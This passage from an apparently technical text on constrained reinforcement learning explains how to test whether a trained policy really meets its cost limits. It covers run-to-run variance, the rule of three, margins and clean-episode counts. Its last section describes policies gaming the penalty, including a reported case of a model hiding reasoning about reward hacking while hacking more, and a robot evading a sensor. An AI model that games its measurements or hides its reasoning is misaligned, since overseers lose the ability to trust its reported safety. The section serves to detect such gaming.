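The cost in a training log is usually an average over episodes, and published results also average over several training runs. In their large comparison of multiplier updates, Spoor and colleagues count a method as meeting a limit of 25 if its average cost over ten runs is below 25. PID control passed on the navigation task PointButton with a mean cost of 24.85 and a standard deviation between runs of 8.39. If the costs of individual runs follow a normal distribution with this mean and standard deviation, 49% of runs exceed the limit and one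 in six have a cost above 33. The average is also uncertain, with a 95% confidence interval of about 19 to 31.

Training with a fixed weight on the same task gave a cost of 14.11 ± 4.93. By the same calculation, only about 1% of runs exceed the limit, but the return was 3.79 instead of 5.41.

The designer should test the exact policy that will be deployed, with its parameters frozen. Costs logged near the end of training come from a series of slightly different policies, and oscillations in the multiplier can push some of them over the limit. *TraCeS* (2025), which learns a constraint from labels on whole trajectories, reports evaluation results separately from its training curves.

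Averaging over episodes hides variation too. A policy with a cost of 0 in nine episodes out of ten and 240 in the tenth has an average cost of 24, which meets a limit of 25. For any cost that can't be negative, an average of 25 guarantees only that at most a quarter of episodes have a cost of 100 or more. If the limit is on the share of episodes above some cost, the designer should test that share directly. A requirement that applies at every step is stricter still. If an episode contains 12 independent checks and the policy passes each one 99% of the time, it passes all 12 in only 89% of episodes.

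If the limit applies to the average cost, the measured average should fall below it by enough to allow for sampling error. Suppose the designer runs 100 test episodes and their costs have a standard deviation of 20. The standard error is 2, so for 95% confidence that the true average is at most 25, the measured average should be no higher than 25 − 1.645 × 2, or about 21.7.

This calculation relies on a normal approximation, which can fail badly if rare episodes are extremely costly. Lim and Yoo use a bound that holds for any independent costs between 0 and a known maximum R:

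margin = √(2s² ln(2/δ)/n) + 7R ln(2/δ)/(3(n − 1))

where s is the standard deviation, n is the number of samples and δ is the accepted chance of error. With s = 20, R = 1,000 and δ = 0.05, the margin is 92 for 100 episodes, which is useless for a limit of 25. For 4,096 episodes it is about 3. Such a guarantee is therefore practical mainly in fast simulators.

### Testing under deployment conditions

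The test should run the policy the same way it will run after deployment. Many policies choose actions at random during training but always take the most probable action after deployment. Suppose the delivery robot from the earlier examples has learned to drive briskly 51% of the time and carefully 49%. Its average cost is 0.102, very close to the limit of 0.1. If it is deployed this way, it will always drive briskly and its cost will be 0.2.

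Other settings can matter just as much, such as the maximum answer length, the mix of easy and hard questions, or the friction of a real floor.

### How many clean episodes are enough

For rare violations, the designer can count the test episodes that contain one. Suppose n independent episodes contain none. If the true violation rate is p, the probability of such a clean test is (1 − p)^n. Setting this to 5% and solving for p gives approximately

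p = 3/n

because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is very close to −3. With 95% confidence, the violation rate is then at most 3/n. Medical researchers call this the rule of three and use it when a drug trial finds no cases of a side effect. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* recommends it for samples of more than 30.

| Claim about the violation rate | Clean episodes needed at 95% confidence | At 99% confidence |
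|---|---|---|
| Below 10% | 29 | 44 |
| Below 1% | 299 | 459 |
| Below 0.1% | 2,995 | 4,603 |

To pass such a test reliably, a policy needs a true violation rate well below the claimed limit. A policy with a true rate of 0.5% satisfies a 1% requirement but has only a 22% chance of completing 300 episodes without a violation. A longer test can allow for some violations. For example, 473 episodes with one violation still support the 1% claim at 95% confidence.

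The designer must choose the number of episodes and allowed violations before the test starts. Adding episodes after a failure until the result looks acceptable makes the stated confidence too high. Testing ten checkpoints on 300 episodes each and deploying the one with no violations has the same effect, so the chosen checkpoint needs a new test.

The episodes must also be independent and typical of deployment. Three hundred drives around the same three warehouses are good evidence about those warehouses but little about a fourth. For a language model, 300 answers to 30 prompts contain less information than one answer to each of 300 prompts.

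### Training with a stricter limit

A policy trained to sit exactly at its limit will often fail these tests, because any error in the wrong direction puts it over the limit. The usual remedy is to train with a stricter limit than the real one. Lim and Yoo add two margins to the measured cost, one for sampling error and one for the difference between the training data and the current policy's behaviour. If the total is still within the limit, the true cost is too, with probability at least 1 − δ. The guarantee holds only if the second margin is large enough, and no one can exactly measure the difference it has to cover.

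*Constrained Reinforcement Learning for Dynamic Optimization under Uncertainty* (Petsagkourakis, Sandoval and colleagues, 2020) tested stricter limits on a simulated bioreactor. The reactor grows cyanobacteria that make phycocyanin, a blue pigment, and the policy controls the light and the inflow of nitrate. One limit applies to the nitrate concentration and the other to the ratio of pigment to biomass. In 99% of production runs, the policy had to stay within both limits from start to finish, although the initial concentrations and some growth parameters varied at random.

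Their procedure works as follows:

1. Train a policy with the real limits and a quadratic penalty.
2. Simulate 500 runs and measure how far each limited quantity spreads above its average at each time. Use these distances as initial margins.
3. Multiply all the margins by a common factor, tighten the limits by the result, and continue training.
4. Simulate 500 more runs and compute a lower confidence bound on the share that stay within the real limits.
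5. Raise the factor if the bound is below 99% and lower it if the bound is above, then return to step 3.

Without margins, the policy exceeded the nitrate limit in the middle of the run and the pigment limit near the end. Adding margins kept it within both limits but lowered the final pigment concentration by about 8%, from 0.172 to 0.159. Some of the excess that the margins correct probably comes from the quadratic penalty, which tends to leave a policy slightly over its limit.

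Petsagkourakis and colleagues aimed for 99% confidence. By their formula, 500 runs can support the claim that a policy stays within the limits at least 99% of the time, at that confidence, only if none of the runs breaks a limit. Because the search tests one policy after another, some policy may pass by luck. A designer who copies the method should therefore repeat the final test on new simulations. The result applies only to the kinds of variation in the simulator. Still, the experiment shows a sensible way to set a margin, because it starts from the measured spread and tightens the limit only as much as the test requires.

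Tightening the limit is less reliable when the real limit is zero. In *AutoCost*, He, Zhao and Liu (2023) trained agents on Safety Gym, a navigation benchmark. CPO and a Lagrangian version of PPO both brought the average cost down to a limit of 0.5, but neither eliminated violations with a limit of 0. They then tried negative limits, which no policy can meet. CPO came close to zero violations at −0.1 and reached zero at −1, with a large loss of reward. The Lagrangian method behaved much as it had with a limit of zero. They explain that when the limit is impossible to meet, CPO updates the policy only to reduce the cost, whereas the Lagrangian method applies roughly the same penalty as before.

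Changing the cost function worked better. When He and colleagues assigned a cost to every step towards the nearest hazard, instead of only to entering one, the Lagrangian method came close to zero violations and kept a satisfactory reward. The same change reduced CPO's reward. They then used an evolutionary search to find an additional cost function, and policies trained with it had no violations in any of their test environments and achieved rewards comparable to the baselines.

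A stricter limit can also slow training. In *Constrained Reinforcement Learning for Dexterous Manipulation* (2023), CPO needed more samples as the cost limit fell. If results vary a lot between runs, a margin wide enough to cover nearly all of them can greatly reduce the return. With the standard deviation of 8.39 on PointButton, the average cost would have to fall to about 11 for 95% of runs to be below 25. At a limit of 10, the only method that met the limit on that task had a return of just 0.47. Training several runs with a modest margin and testing each on new episodes may give a better policy for the same effort.

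### When only the measured cost falls

All these tests measure the violation, and training pushes the policy to lower that measurement. The policy can do this by behaving better or by making violations harder to detect. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), as quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026), describes one small training run in which pressure on a model's written reasoning made mentions of reward hacking rarer while signs of the hacking itself became more common.

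Suppose a robot brakes too hard in 10% of episodes and a sensor detects 90% of these cases, so the measured rate is 9%. The limit is 5%, so the multiplier λ rises. The robot then learns a different way of braking, which is too hard in 12% of episodes, but the sensor detects only a quarter of these cases. The measured rate falls to 3%, and the multiplier update starts to lower λ even though the robot now brakes too hard more often.

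The designer can find this problem by checking the policy with a measure outside the penalty, such as the number of damaged parcels for the robot or human review of a random sample of answers for a language model. The sample has to include episodes that the penalised measure did not flag, because hidden violations are among them. The most informative figure is the proportion of independently found violations that the penalised measure also detects. If this proportion falls during training, as it does from 90% to 25% in the example, the policy is probably learning to avoid detection.

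When that happens, the designer should repair the measurement before training further. Adding the independent check to the penalty may help for a while, but the policy can learn to evade the check too, and the designer needs a new one. Repeatedly choosing checkpoints by their results on the check has a similar but weaker effect.

If detection is imperfect, the designer also needs more episodes without an alarm to support the same claim. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* advises researchers who find no side effects to ask how thorough their methods of detection were. If a sensor detects 60% of violating episodes, 300 episodes without an alarm put an upper bound of 1% on the rate of detected violations, but the true rate could be as high as 1.7%. The designer would need about 500 such episodes to support a claim that the true rate is at most 1%.
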